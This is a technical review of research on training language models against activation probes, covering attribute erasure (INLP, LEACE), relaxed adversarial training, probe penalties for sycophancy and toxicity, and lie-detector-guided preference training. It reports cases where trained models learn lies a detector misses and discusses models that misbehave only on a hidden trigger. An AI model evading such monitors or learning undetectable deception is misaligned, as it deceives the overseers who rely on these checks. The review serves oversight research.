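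The lowest recovery accuracies in any of these settings were 54.8% for race, 54.1% for gender and 53.2% for age. Each is the best result from more than a dozen configurations on development data, so accuracy on a fresh test might well be higher. Race was also easier to recover when it was correlated with sentiment in the training data. In that case, a new classifier recovered race with 60.6% accuracy after the model was trained against one adversary and 58.6% after it was trained against five. With larger adversaries, accuracy was between 63.8% and 69.4%.

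### Why chance accuracy proves so little

If an adversary performs no better than chance, that particular classifier, with its current weights, can't predict the attribute. Showing that the information is gone would require showing that no classifier can predict it.

Adversarial training can cycle instead of converging, as a simple example shows. Suppose each activation is a single number, d is the gap between the two groups' averages, and u is the adversary's weight. The adversary adjusts u to raise u·d, and the network adjusts d to lower it. With small steps, u changes in proportion to d, and d changes in proportion to −u. Then u² + d² stays constant, so the pair (u, d) circles (0, 0) without ever reaching it.

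The adversary's accuracy is above 50% while u and d have the same sign and below 50% while their signs differ. It fluctuates around 50%, much as it did in Elazar and Goldberg's runs, but the gap returns to its full size twice in every cycle. A new classifier fitted then would recover the attribute. Cycling is only one possible explanation, because the cross-entropy loss used in practice damps it and Elazar and Goldberg did not test whether their runs cycled. A simpler explanation is that the adversary always trains on activations that are still changing, while a new classifier can train for as long as it needs on fixed activations.

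A retrained probe performing at chance is better evidence that the information has been removed than an adversary performing at chance, but the result applies only to the kind of classifier the developer fitted.

### Removing linear information by projection

Other researchers removed attributes by calculation instead. In *Null It Out* (2020), Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They fit a linear classifier with weights w to the activations and then delete the part of every activation that lies along w:

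h ← h − (w·h / w·w)·w

Projecting out the linear classifier's direction makes that classifier give every input the same score. Among the projections that do this while deleting the fewest dimensions, this one changes the distances between activations least. But a new linear classifier can often still beat chance, so the method fits another one, deletes its direction too, and repeats.

One round may not be enough. Suppose, for example, that the two groups have average activations of (1, 1) and (0, 0), and the second number is much noisier than the first. The classifier relies almost entirely on the first number. Deleting that number leaves the second, whose averages still differ by 1. A second round deletes it too, leaving nothing. Removing only the direction (1, 1), the difference between the averages, would have made the averages equal and kept one dimension.

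*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared a single projection based on the group averages with 35 rounds of INLP for removing gender from word vectors. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and changed the rest of the space less, although INLP did better on one standard test of bias. *Shielded Representations* (2023) makes the related objection that every projection shrinks the vectors, so enough projections would reduce them to zero. Its method follows the gradients of a non-linear classifier instead.

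Ravfogel and colleagues later returned to adversarial training with a method called RLACE. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes it as a game in which one player fits a linear predictor of the attribute and the other chooses a projection of limited rank to make that predictor fail.

Belrose and colleagues then found an exact solution that needs neither a game nor repeated rounds. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the covariance between the activations and the attribute zero. For an attribute with two values, this means that both groups have the same average activation. When the activations' covariance matrix Σ is invertible, the edit is

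h ← h − W⁻¹·P·W·(h − μ)

where μ is the average activation and W = Σ^(−1/2) rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. In that rescaled space, P picks out the direction in which the groups' averages differ. The formula then converts this component back to the original scale and subtracts it. Of all linear edits with a constant shift that equalise the averages, this one makes the smallest expected squared change. A variant can make a smaller edit if the label of every input is known. For a two-valued attribute, it simply shifts each group by a constant until the averages match.

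After this edit, no linear predictor of the attribute can achieve a lower cross-entropy loss than a constant guess. The same is true for other convex losses, but not for accuracy or AUC. Suppose a third of the bad responses have an activation of −2 and the rest have 1, while every good response has 0. Both groups average 0, so a logistic probe fitted to equal numbers of each would give the activation a weight of zero. But a threshold of 0.5 flags two thirds of the bad responses and none of the good ones, and the activation's AUC is 0.67. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUC in general.

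A non-linear classifier can do even better, and in this example it can separate the groups perfectly by squaring the activation. The network's layers are also non-linear, so a later layer could make the attribute linearly readable again. Equal averages over all the data can also hide differences within parts of it, so *Erasing the Wrong Thing* considers a stricter condition that applies separately within each class of the main task. The paper also describes other refinements, including SPLINCE, which preserves the covariance between the activations and the task label, and distributional methods, which aim to make the activations fully independent of the attribute.

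### Judging behaviour on inputs that nobody can generate

Relaxed adversarial training is a proposal about what a model would do, whereas the adversaries and projections above concern what its activations contain. It builds on ordinary adversarial training, in which an adversary searches for inputs that make a model fail and the developer trains on them. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) applied this method to a classifier that filtered text completions for injuries, and gave human adversaries a software tool to help them find its failures.

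Such a search can't cover inputs that nobody can produce. Evan Hubinger's forum post *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) takes an example from Paul Christiano, who first proposed the relaxed method. A model might misbehave only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody has factored. No adversary could produce that input during training, but it may appear one day.

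Good behaviour in training is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably n times and will act m more times under the same conditions. If every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, the chance of at least one failure is m/(m + n + 1). After a million training steps without a failure, this chance is about 1% over the next 10,000 uses and about 50% over the next million.

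Christiano's relaxation is to let the adversary *describe* a troublesome situation instead of producing it. He called such a description a pseudo-input. It should still be easy enough for the model never to behave unacceptably on any pseudo-input, and easy for the adversary to find one on which it does, if any exist. In Hubinger's version, an overseer estimates two probabilities, and training penalises their product:

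penalty = P(an input in use fits the description) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, given that it fits)

If one input in 10,000 fits the description and the model would misbehave on 90% of those, the penalty is 0.00009. The overseer is an amplified version of the model, such as a person who can consult the model. It can't estimate the probability of misbehavior on those inputs by running the model, because the inputs don't exist, so it has to examine the model's internals. Hubinger wants the overseer to remain uncertain by default and to give a low penalty only when the internals are clear enough to justify one. He thinks the hardest requirement to meet is that a model be this transparent and still competitive with other models.

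A deception probe is a very limited overseer of this kind, because it reads the model's internals only on existing text and makes no predictions about other situations. A model could game the overseer's penalty, just as it could game a probe's score. Hubinger's partial answer is to check the model so often that it can't become able to mislead the overseer between checks. If a check found a problem, the overseer could search saved versions of the model for the point where it began, and the developer would retrain from just before then. The post is theoretical and doesn't test any of this on a trained model.

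Latent adversarial training has a similar name but works differently. The adversary adds a small change δ to the model's activations, choosing it to make the output as bad as possible, and training then adjusts the weights θ so that the model behaves well anyway:

minimise over θ the maximum, over all δ with |δ| ≤ ε, of L(h + δ)

The method has the same motivation as Christiano's, because the altered activations can substitute for inputs that nobody knows how to write. But L measures the model's output, so the method does not need a probe or an overseer that reads the model's internals.

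### Erasing an attribute and changing conduct

Domain-adversarial training and the projection methods are meant to erase an attribute, so they succeed when a new classifier can do no better than guess. A developer who trains against a deception probe wants the model to lie less and any remaining lies to stay detectable. Elazar and Goldberg's 56% accuracy was a failure at erasure, but it would be mildly encouraging to a developer who wants lies to stay detectable, because a retrained probe could still find some signal, although one far too weak for monitoring.

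The network also had fewer options in the older experiments, because a tweet's author is fixed before the network reads the tweet. The network could raise the adversary's loss only by changing its activations. A language model that writes its own responses can also lower a probe's score by telling the truth, and the older results can't show how often training would lead to that outcome. They are closest to fine-tuning on fixed texts, where the model doesn't choose the words. Later researchers have also retrained probes in that setting to see what information remained in the activations.

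Gradient reversal also pushes the two groups of activations together. If it fully succeeded with lies and honest answers, no probe at that layer could tell them apart. Without the reversal, the same joint training makes the network and the probe reduce the same loss, so the signal becomes easier to read. Later work trains a hallucination probe this way, together with a small adapter.

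## Fine-tuning on fixed data with probe scores

In an early experiment, Papadatos and Freedman fitted a probe to the activations of a reward model as it processed answers from a separate language model, which they left unchanged. Wehner and Fritz later used probe scores to change the weights of the model that wrote the text.

### A probe inside the reward model

Papadatos and Freedman wanted to reduce feedback sycophancy, which means praising or criticising a text because the user likes or dislikes it. They asked a model to comment on a poem with no opinion from the user, again after the user said they really liked the poem, and again after the user said they really disliked it. GPT-4 then judged whether each of the last two comments was more positive than the first. The positivity gap is the rate of more positive comments when the user liked the poem minus the rate when the user disliked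 it. It is near zero for a model that ignores the user's opinion and 100 points for one that only echoes it. For Starling-LM, an open model trained with reinforcement learning, the rates were 70% and 7%, a gap of 63 points.

*Training Language Models Against Activation Probes* used only 398 labelled examples for its probe and kept a fifth of them for testing. One set contained questions of opinion, where agreeing with the user counted as sycophantic. A probe fitted only to that set gave high scores to any agreement, even with true statements. The paper therefore added questions with known answers, where agreement counted as sycophantic only if the user was wrong. The remaining examples were open-ended questions and comments on poems. At layer 16, the probe classified 94% of the test examples correctly.

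They subtracted its score S from the ordinary reward R:

new reward = R − λ·S

S is the probe's output before the sigmoid. It is negative for answers the probe classifies as non-sycophantic, so those answers gain reward. To set λ, they generated 32 comments on each poem in a set and measured how much R and S varied. They chose λ so that the penalty varied three quarters as much as the ordinary reward, which kept the ordinary reward dominant.

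Another open model, OpenChat-3.5, wrote the comments for best-of-N selection, with N up to 32. With UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, selecting by the ordinary reward on 300 poems widened the positivity gap as the number of comments grew, while selecting by the new reward narrowed it. With a smaller reward model, Starling-RM, the ordinary reward already narrowed the gap, and adding the penalty narrowed it further.

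GPT-4 made its judgements without the probe, so the narrower gap is evidence of a change in behaviour, not just in the probe score. In a trial on 20 poems, GPT-4 changed its verdict 17.5% of the time when the two comments swapped places, so Papadatos and Freedman ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results. The gap does not measure whether the comments were accurate or useful.

Selecting from 32 answers is also a weak test of probe gaming. If the model writes a certain kind of misleading comment once in a thousand attempts, only about 3% of sets of 32 will contain one. Selection can't make the model write such comments more often, as training could.

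### Toxicity in a small model

Wehner and Fritz changed the model's weights and then checked whether probes still worked. They used a version of Gemma-3-1B without alignment training, because the instruction-tuned version rarely writes anything toxic. They prompted the model to respond to toxic comments from Civil Comments, a collection of about two million public comments.

They fitted ten logistic probes to the average layer-20 activations of responses up to 64 tokens long. They fitted each probe on its own 500 responses, which a RoBERTa text classifier had labelled as toxic or not.

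For DPO, *Training Language Models Against Activation Probes* used one probe's scores to pick a preferred and a rejected response to each of 10,000 prompts. It trained on 70% of the pairs, with a beta of 0.1. A second run used the average score of all ten probes, and a comparison run used the text classifier to choose the pairs.

| Pairs chosen by | Toxicity rate | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
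|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.23 | | | |
| Text classifier | 0.11 | none used | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 0.14 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 0.15 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The comparison run trained with the text classifier reduced toxicity most, but it was optimized directly for the evaluation metric, since the toxicity rate is the share of responses that the same classifier flags. Wehner and Fritz didn't expect probes to do better here because toxicity is easy to see in text. They wanted to know whether training against probes works at all.

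In the SFT runs, the model learned to reproduce 10,000 toxic comments, with the frozen probe's score added to the loss. A developer might do this to train a model on unfiltered social media posts without making it more toxic.

| Training | Toxicity rate | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 0.22 | | | |
| No penalty | 0.38 | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
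| One probe | 0.35 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Ten probes | 0.35 | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The penalty prevented very little of the increase, if any. Each toxicity rate comes from 100 test prompts and a single training run, so the difference between 0.38 and 0.35 is three responses. Its standard error is about seven percentage points if we treat the two sets of responses as independent. The fall from 0.23 to 0.14 under DPO is more convincing, but it could still be chance, because the standard error of that nine-point difference is about five and a half points. Toxicity also fell in the other two DPO runs, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

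A heavier penalty did not clearly help either. Wehner and Fritz tried values of λ from 1 to 1,000 with three ways of combining the ten probes. Toxicity rates across the twelve runs ranged from 0.32 to 0.42, compared with 0.40 without a penalty. If lowering the probe's score reliably lowered toxicity, a penalty a thousand times heavier should have had a visible effect, although a test on 100 prompts could miss a modest one. In every run, the model was also learning to reproduce only toxic texts, which worked against the penalty.

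Neither method seemed to damage the model's general language ability. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how poorly a model predicts each token, stayed near 37 in all three DPO runs and near 34 in all three SFT runs.

### Why toxicity stayed detectable after DPO

Oddly, in the DPO table, toxicity was harder to detect after training with the text classifier than after training with probes. Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO teaches the model to distinguish preferred from rejected responses. They argue that when a probe has chosen the pairs, this training favors keeping the features that the probe uses, and that a text classifier does not have this effect because the model has no access to the representations the classifier uses.

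This explanation has a problem, because DPO gives the model no access to the probe's representations either. The loss for one pair is

loss = −log sigmoid(β·(r⁺ − r⁻)), where r = log(π(y)/π0(y))

and r⁺ and r⁻ are the values of r for the preferred and rejected responses. The loss depends only on how probable the model makes the two texts. Wehner and Fritz drew the pairs once, from the base model, and after that a pair chosen by a probe is simply two texts with a label, like a pair chosen by the classifier. Nothing in the loss rewards the model for keeping the layer-20 feature or for hiding it. DPO also samples no new responses, unlike GRPO, which Cundy and Gleave compared with it under a lie detector, so responses that the probe misjudges can't multiply from one batch to the next.

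A weaker version of the hypothesis could still be true. A probe picks pairs whose members differ along a direction the model already computes. Using that direction may be the easiest way for gradient descent to separate the members, which would leave the direction intact or strengthen it. The members of the classifier's pairs may differ in ways that layer 20 represents less clearly. This would matter only if many of the pairs were different in the two runs, and the paper doesn't report how often the probe and the classifier chose the same ones.

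Earlier work suggests that toxicity would remain detectable after DPO anyway. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) trained GPT-2 with DPO to be less toxic and found that its weights barely changed, including the vectors that promote toxic words. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) extended this to four models. Average toxicity scores fell from about 0.5 to between 0.19 and 0.25, yet the vectors that neurons add to the activations had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with those from before training. The earlier paper had attributed the drop in toxicity to weaker activity in a few toxic neurons, but Yang and colleagues found that those neurons accounted for only 2.5 to 24% of it. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons. About half of the neurons moved the activations away from a toxicity probe's direction and the others moved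 them towards it, but the net movement was away.

A net shift of this kind can lower a probe's scores without changing their order, which would leave the AUC high. If this happened, the probe runs behaved as DPO normally does, and the AUC of 0.770 after training with the classifier is the result that needs explaining.

The retrained probes' AUC of 0.77 probably understates how much information was left. The held-out probes, fitted before training, reached 0.866 on the same model. They are also linear, so the best possible linear probe must reach at least 0.866 on the same responses. The retrained probes' lower score suggests that they fitted poorly, perhaps because they had too few toxic responses to learn from. Their AUC is also uncertain, with a standard error of about 0.09, because only 11 of the 100 responses were toxic.

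The remaining toxic responses may also have been harder to classify. Training against the classifier removes the responses it rates as most toxic, and the rest may score just above its threshold of 0.5. The same classifier supplied the labels for the AUC, so a probe would then have to separate responses that scored 0.55 from ones that scored 0.45. A fairer comparison would test every model's probes on one fixed set of texts.

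Training that does not target a probe can also make information harder to recover. *Represented but misread* (2026) fitted separate probes for a text's authorship to base models and to their post-trained versions. In four of six model families, probes at the last position before the answer did worse on the post-trained version for at least one collection of texts. The performance of probes on the text's own tokens changed little. A lower AUC after fine-tuning therefore does not by itself show that the model has learned to evade a probe.

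Toxicity is also an easy case, because two responses whose activations differ in toxicity will usually differ in their text as well. With deception, two answers can look equally plausible when only one is a lie, and if the probe mislabels such a pair, training on it teaches the model to prefer the lie. Even for toxicity, Wehner and Fritz say they can't tell whether DPO removed the toxic processing or the model still represents toxicity while writing harmless responses.

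### More probes, held-out probes and new probes

Using ten probes instead of one made no detectable difference to toxicity in these tests. In the DPO runs, the held-out AUC rose from 0.938 to 0.994, but ten probes also used 5,000 labelled samples, while one used 500. The higher AUC may come from the extra data. Wehner and Fritz did not train against a single probe fitted to all 5,000 samples.

The ten probes' weight vectors have an average similarity of only 0.25, which suggests that the extra data could matter a lot. If each vector is a shared direction plus independent noise of equal size, a single probe has a similarity of 0.5 with the shared direction, while the average of ten has a similarity of about 0.88. Averaging would then produce cleaner labels even if the probes had no useful diversity.

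The SFT runs rotated through the ten probes one at a time because this gave the lowest average toxicity of the three ways of combining them (0.35, against 0.39 for the other two). Using ten probes instead of one gave a higher final AUC for the training probes but not for the held-out or retrained ones.

After SFT with one probe, the training probe's AUC was 0.032 lower than after plain SFT, while the held-out probes' AUC was only 0.010 lower. Evasion of the training probe would produce this pattern, but the effect is small and comes from one run. In DPO, the training probe remained more accurate than the held-out probes, so there is no sign that the model evaded it.

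Retraining helped after SFT with one probe, where new probes reached an AUC of 0.973. Wehner and Fritz conclude more generally that retraining restores accuracy and makes ensembles largely unnecessary. Their DPO results don't support the claim about accuracy, because the retrained probes did slightly worse than the held-out ones in both probe runs and much worse in the classifier run.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* provides stronger evidence on retraining. It put probe scores in the loss and trained on the model's own new responses. For harmful requests, it used Mistral 7B, which has no built-in moderation, and a Llama 3 8B model whose tendency to refuse had been removed. The table gives harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1 for 40 test requests. The sixteen probes differ from the single linear probe both in number and in using non-linear features of the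 activations.

| Probe during training | Llama, one probe | Llama, sixteen | Mistral, one probe | Mistral, sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Frozen | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Updated after each step | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Refitted from scratch after each step | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Sixteen frozen probes protected no better than one, and a separate test gave similar results with anywhere from 1 to 64 probes. Updating or refitting the probes made far more difference than adding more. The first probe soon became out of date, and the updated probes' weights rotated by up to about 90 degrees from their starting direction.

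The paper also confirms what Wehner and Fritz suspected about their own runs. Under a frozen probe, the scores of harmful and harmless responses fell together until the harmful ones dropped below the threshold. New linear probes could still separate the two groups, with an AUC of 0.88 for Mistral and 0.90 for Llama, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. These AUCs were measured on an existing dataset of responses, so they show that the trained models still distinguish harmful text that others wrote. They are weaker evidence about detecting the models' own harmful responses.

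Although harmfulness scores fell, at most 1% of responses at the best checkpoints with updated probes were explicit refusals. Many responses avoided the harmful request by treating it as a harmless one, and a large share were broken or repetitive text, particularly from Mistral. The improvement was also fragile. Further training on 400 harmless conversations raised the harmfulness of the Llama model trained with sixteen updated probes from 0.09 to 0.83, while the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct stayed at about 0.12.

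*Alignment via Training Against Probes* reported a more encouraging result for honesty. It trained Qwen3-14B against updated probes and tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says it believes. Honesty rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with several, and the answers stayed coherent. New probes had an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 on data like those used to fit them. On MASK, probe AUC was only 0.73 before training and about 0.7 afterwards, so training preserved a detector that was already weak on the benchmark used to measure the honesty gain.

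Retraining a probe can only recover information that is still in the activations. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), which studies explanations of a model's activations, describes one case where the information remained and another where it was gone. In the first, existing probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training, and realigning them with the new activations restored their accuracy. A rotation alone recovered about half of the lost accuracy, and the rest needed a more general linear change. In the second, training had removed the information that a probe couldn't recover, and new probes failed too.

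A developer also needs accurate labels to fit a new probe. Toxicity labels are easy to get because a text classifier can label the trained model's responses. New lies are much harder to label, especially if the developer wanted a probe because the text alone did not reveal them.

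## Preference training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave use a probe to decide which responses a careful labeller should check, a scheme they call SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors). Some models trained this way became honest, while others learned to tell lies the probe missed. The outcome depended mainly on the probe's accuracy, the training algorithm and the KL penalty.

### The dataset and the simulated labellers

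Cundy and Gleave used several large language models to write DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 pairs of answers. Each pair comes from a simulated conversation where an AI assistant has a list of facts, including something sensitive, and a user asks about it. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident and the deceptive one denies it. An answer counts as deceptive only if it contradicts the facts in the conversation, so a careful reader can always spot the lie.

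A tenth of the 5% of pairs used for the detector served only to set its threshold. Another 5% were reserved for testing the trained models, which left 58,500 pairs for preference training. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model used in most of the runs, the probe had an AUC of 0.993. It caught about 68% of lies at an FPR of 0.1% and about 91% at an FPR of 1%. To catch more than 99%, it had to flag over 10% of the honest answers.

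A formula took the place of human labellers. It gives each answer a reward and turns the two rewards into a probability:

P(labeller prefers the truth) = exp(R_truth) / (exp(R_truth) + exp(R_lie))

With rewards of 1 for the truth, 2 for a missed lie and −1 for a caught one, a missed lie beats the truth 73% of the time. A caught lie should beat the truth 1/(1 + e²) of the time, or about 12%. The paper gives 5%, which is probably a mistake, as it would require a gap of 3 between the rewards instead of 2. In a forum post about the work, *Avoiding AI Deception*, the truth beat a caught lie 88% of the time, which agrees with 12%. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, a follow-up by Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), whose team includes both original authors, gives the same figure.

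The probe saves money when lies are rare. Suppose one response in ten is a lie, and the developer fits a cheaper probe to only 300 lies, with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5%. By Cundy and Gleave's formula, the scheme then needs 18,000 careful labels for 120,000 responses. Spread at random, those labels would catch 15% of the lies, and the average reward for lying would be 2 − 3 × 0.15 = 1.55, more than for telling the truth. With the probe choosing what to check, the average is −0.4. (The paper prints 1.475 for random checks, which leads to the same conclusion.)

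### From the labels to the model

Cundy and Gleave first fine-tuned the model on the preferred answers and used the result as the reference model for the KL penalty. For DPO, they then trained directly on the labelled pairs. GRPO needs a reward for every new response, so they trained a separate reward model on the same pairs. Each GRPO run sampled 150,000 responses, eight per prompt.

The probe only produces the labels, so no gradient flows through it during GRPO. Cundy and Gleave also used the probe to score the trained models' responses from the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so when the probe misses a lie in their main results, it is because of the lie's text.

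Before any of this training, the 8-billion-parameter model lied in about 22% of its answers. Many of these lies were innocuous or came in scenarios where outsiders forced the assistant to lie.

### When lying pays

The table shows three trained models, each tested on 100 prompts. The two middle columns follow from the labelling rewards and are not in the paper.

| Algorithm | Detector TPR | Pairs where labellers prefer the lie | Average reward for a random lie | Lies after training |
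|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | −0.85 | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 0.29 | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 23% | −0.46 | 15% |

In the second row, the labellers preferred the truth in most pairs, and the trained model lied almost every time.

If a model lies without regard to the detector, and the detector's TPR is t, the average reward for a lie is

t × (−1) + (1 − t) × 2 = 2 − 3t

Cundy and Gleave give this formula but do not calculate the TPR below which lying gets more reward than telling the truth. The truth gets a reward of 1, so a random lie has a higher expected reward only if 2 − 3t is greater than 1, which means a TPR below one third. The threshold would be similar, about 38%, for a reward model that could not distinguish caught lies from missed ones, because it would rank lies above the truth only if they won more than half of the pairs.

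The GRPO models turned deceptive at a much higher TPR. According to the main text, they lied in most answers once the TPR fell below about 70 to 75%, although an appendix gives a threshold closer to 60%. At a TPR of 70%, a random lie receives an average reward of −0.1. For lying to be worthwhile at that TPR, the detector must have caught fewer than a third of these models' lies, so the models must have favoured lies that it misses. This is consistent with the measurements, which show that the trained models' lies almost always escaped the detector used for their labels.

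This calculation doesn't show how the models came to favour such lies. GRPO may have shifted them from one kind of lie to another. The detector may also have been worse at catching the models' own lies from the start, since a TPR measured on DolusChat covers only lies that other models wrote. Hollinsworth and colleagues collected lies from two Llama models, which told most of them after being instructed to deceive and a few spontaneously. The detector separated the instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, but it flagged only 9% of the spontaneous lies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those from the 70-billion-parameter model. They caution that the spontaneous lies were subtle, and that some of the answers revealed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful ones did. Even so, if a detector catches only 9% of a model's natural lies, the formula gives a lie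 an average reward of 1.73 before the model has adapted.

### Why an accurate detector helped

Accurate detectors led to honest models even though missed lies still received the highest reward. Cundy and Gleave suggest that this happened because the reward model had too few examples of missed lies to learn what they had in common. With a TPR of 57%, about 25,000 of the 58,500 training pairs contain a missed lie. With a TPR of 95%, only about 2,900 do, and the truthful response is still preferred in more than a quarter of the pairs with a missed lie.

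They tested this idea with a stronger reward model. The ordinary one is trained only on which answer won each comparison, while the stronger one is trained on the exact reward of every answer, which directly shows which lies the detector missed. This extra information made the detector easier to evade. With the stronger reward model, GRPO produced honest models only above a TPR of about 75%, compared with about 60% for the ordinary one by the same appendix's estimate.

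The stronger reward model recognised about 35% of missed lies when the detector's TPR was 88%, and about 55% when it was 70%. With the same drop in TPR, the share of answers that were lies rose from about 25% to about 90%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the reward model's improvement alone can explain such a large increase. GRPO could amplify a small difference from one batch to the next.

If the model stays honest because missed lies are scarce, the amount of preference data matters too. With ten times as many pairs, a 95% detector would miss about 29,000 lies, more than the 57% detector missed in the original data. A TPR that was high enough for 58,500 pairs may therefore be too low for a much larger dataset. Nobody has yet tested whether a 95% detector would still lead to an honest model with that much data.

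### GRPO and DPO

With DPO, lying stayed below 25% at realistic TPRs and rose only gradually as the detector got worse. This is much better than GRPO's worst results, but the original model already lied in about 22% of its answers, so DPO with a weak detector left the model about as honest as before. That is still notable because the labels increasingly favoured lies as the TPR fell.

Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. A model trained with GRPO can find a type of lie that works and produce more of it, while a model trained with DPO sees one fixed pair per prompt, which makes it hard to learn which features of a lie made it win. The DPO model can still learn how often lies win overall. Cundy and Gleave compare the DPO results with a straight line showing the share of pairs in which the labellers preferred the lie. They give the line's end points as 73% at a TPR of zero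 and 5% at a TPR of 100%, though the second figure should be 12%. The DPO results were much closer to their line than the GRPO results were. On the corrected line, the value for the DPO model in the table is 23%, and that model lied in 15% of its answers.

Exploration is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the two algorithms differed in more than sampling. Only GRPO learned from a reward model, and the DPO runs added a term that directly raised the probability of the preferred answers. Training with DPO on fresh responses, sampled from the model and labeled during training, would be a cleaner test. Hollinsworth and colleagues left DPO out of the follow-up because its limited exploration makes it a weaker stress test, so the evidence for this result comes from the original runs.

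### The KL penalty

With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, the weight of the KL penalty, beta, largely determined the outcome under GRPO. When beta was below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. As beta rose, lying fell towards zero, which is the direction expected from the KL-regularised optimum when the reference model seldom lies. Responses also became repetitive and formulaic at the lowest values of beta, but were much more varied at the default of 0.1.

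Beta made much less difference when the detector caught about 91% of lies. The reward model had probably learned little about the missed lies, so the penalty would have had little to restrain.

The DPO models lied less than 10% of the time at every beta Cundy and Gleave tried, and they take this as further evidence that DPO and GRPO behave differently. But they varied beta for DPO only with a detector that caught about 90% of lies, and at that detection rate GRPO was not very sensitive to beta either. A fair comparison would repeat the DPO runs with the detector that caught 68% of lies.

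In the follow-up, Hollinsworth and colleagues adjusted beta during each run to keep the KL divergence near 0.15, because a fixed beta lets some models drift further than others. Lower TPRs still led to more lying. A set of runs with a fixed beta gave similar rates of undetected lies despite quite different divergences. The strength of the penalty may therefore matter less in their setup than in the original runs at 68% TPR, but they did not test this by varying the target divergence.

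### Larger models

Cundy and Gleave trained models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters with GRPO. All three had low rates of lying when the detector's TPR was above 90%, and the results at lower TPRs were too noisy to show a trend. Larger models could be safer because their detectors are more accurate, with AUC rising from 0.981 at 1 billion parameters to 0.995 at 70 billion. They could also be more dangerous, because a larger reward model might learn the detector's blind spots from fewer examples.

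The follow-up used a close relative of GRPO to train Llama models of up to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models of up to 32 billion. With a 99% TPR detector, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The 405-billion-parameter model had only one run at each setting, but for detectors with a TPR of at least 80%, the downward trend was significant even when that model was excluded.

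Larger models also lied less before training. The smallest ones gave deceptive answers about 80% of the time, often because they made things up, while the largest gave deceptive answers less than 20% of the time. An undetected-lie rate of 14% is therefore a modest improvement for the largest model, while 34% is a big improvement for the smallest.

Larger reward models were indeed more of a problem. When the detector's TPR was 80% or less, they ranked missed lies above honest answers more reliably than smaller ones did. Hollinsworth and colleagues think more honest reference models made up for this. They ran regressions on fourteen groups of runs to predict the final rate of undetected lies. In twelve groups, they could not distinguish the effect of the reward model's preference for missed lies from that of the reference model's own lying. Both predicted more undetected lies, but these are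 correlations between runs that also differed in other ways, such as model size.

### Doing without the careful labeller

Cundy and Gleave also tried a variant, SOLiD-Defer, which gives every flagged answer a reward of −1 without checking it. With an 80% TPR and a 1% FPR, this saves 48,600 careful labels over 60,000 pairs. The results were similar to those of the full scheme up to a TPR of about 90%, but near 95%, one model lied much more. They suspected that false positives were the cause, because rejecting honest answers that resemble lies gives the reward model extra information about the detector.

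Hollinsworth and colleagues did not see this problem again, even when the detector wrongly flagged about half of the honest answers. The false positives may only have added noise to the labels. If so, the careful labeller adds little once there is a detector, at least on DolusChat.

### Finding the lies after training

Most answers from the GRPO model trained with the 57% detector scored below the threshold used for labelling, but many still scored well above typical honest answers. A lower threshold would catch more lies but also flag more honest answers. That might be acceptable in a one-off audit, where a developer only needs to learn that a model has started lying.

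In the follow-up, Hollinsworth and colleagues fitted a new probe to the trained model's activations, using the same procedure as for the original. The rate of undetected lies stayed the same, to within the variation between runs. Refitting the probe made a large difference in the fine-tuning experiments that put a probe's score in the loss. The contrast makes sense because SOLiD puts no direct pressure on the activations. The policy's text had changed, and a new probe fitted to the old kind of lie missed the same kinds of lies as the original. Fitting one to the policy's own undetected lies might work better, but the developer would have to find and label those lies first.

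The measured rate of lying also depends on the judge. Both teams used GPT-4o, but the follow-up gave it stricter instructions. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained with a 70% TPR detector, GPT-4o counted 57.5% of answers as lies under the original instructions and 74% under the stricter ones. A human who did not know which instructions had produced each verdict agreed with the stricter judge in 28 of the 33 disputed cases. For the untrained model, the rates were much closer, at 23.5% and 30%. Cundy and Gleave's figures therefore probably understate lying, especially for models that learned to evade the detector. Nobody has reassessed the DPO models with the stricter judge, so their advantage over GRPO could be larger or smaller than it appears.

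### How far the results carry over

These models were all trained on one dataset, DolusChat. Cundy and Gleave expect the same factors to matter elsewhere, but think the TPR at which GRPO-trained models turn deceptive will depend on the data. They also used a fixed formula in place of labellers, based only on honesty and detection. Real labellers also compare answers for usefulness, and often see two honest answers or two lies. DolusChat has no measure of usefulness, so the experiments can't show how much a strong KL penalty interferes with whatever else a model is supposed to learn.

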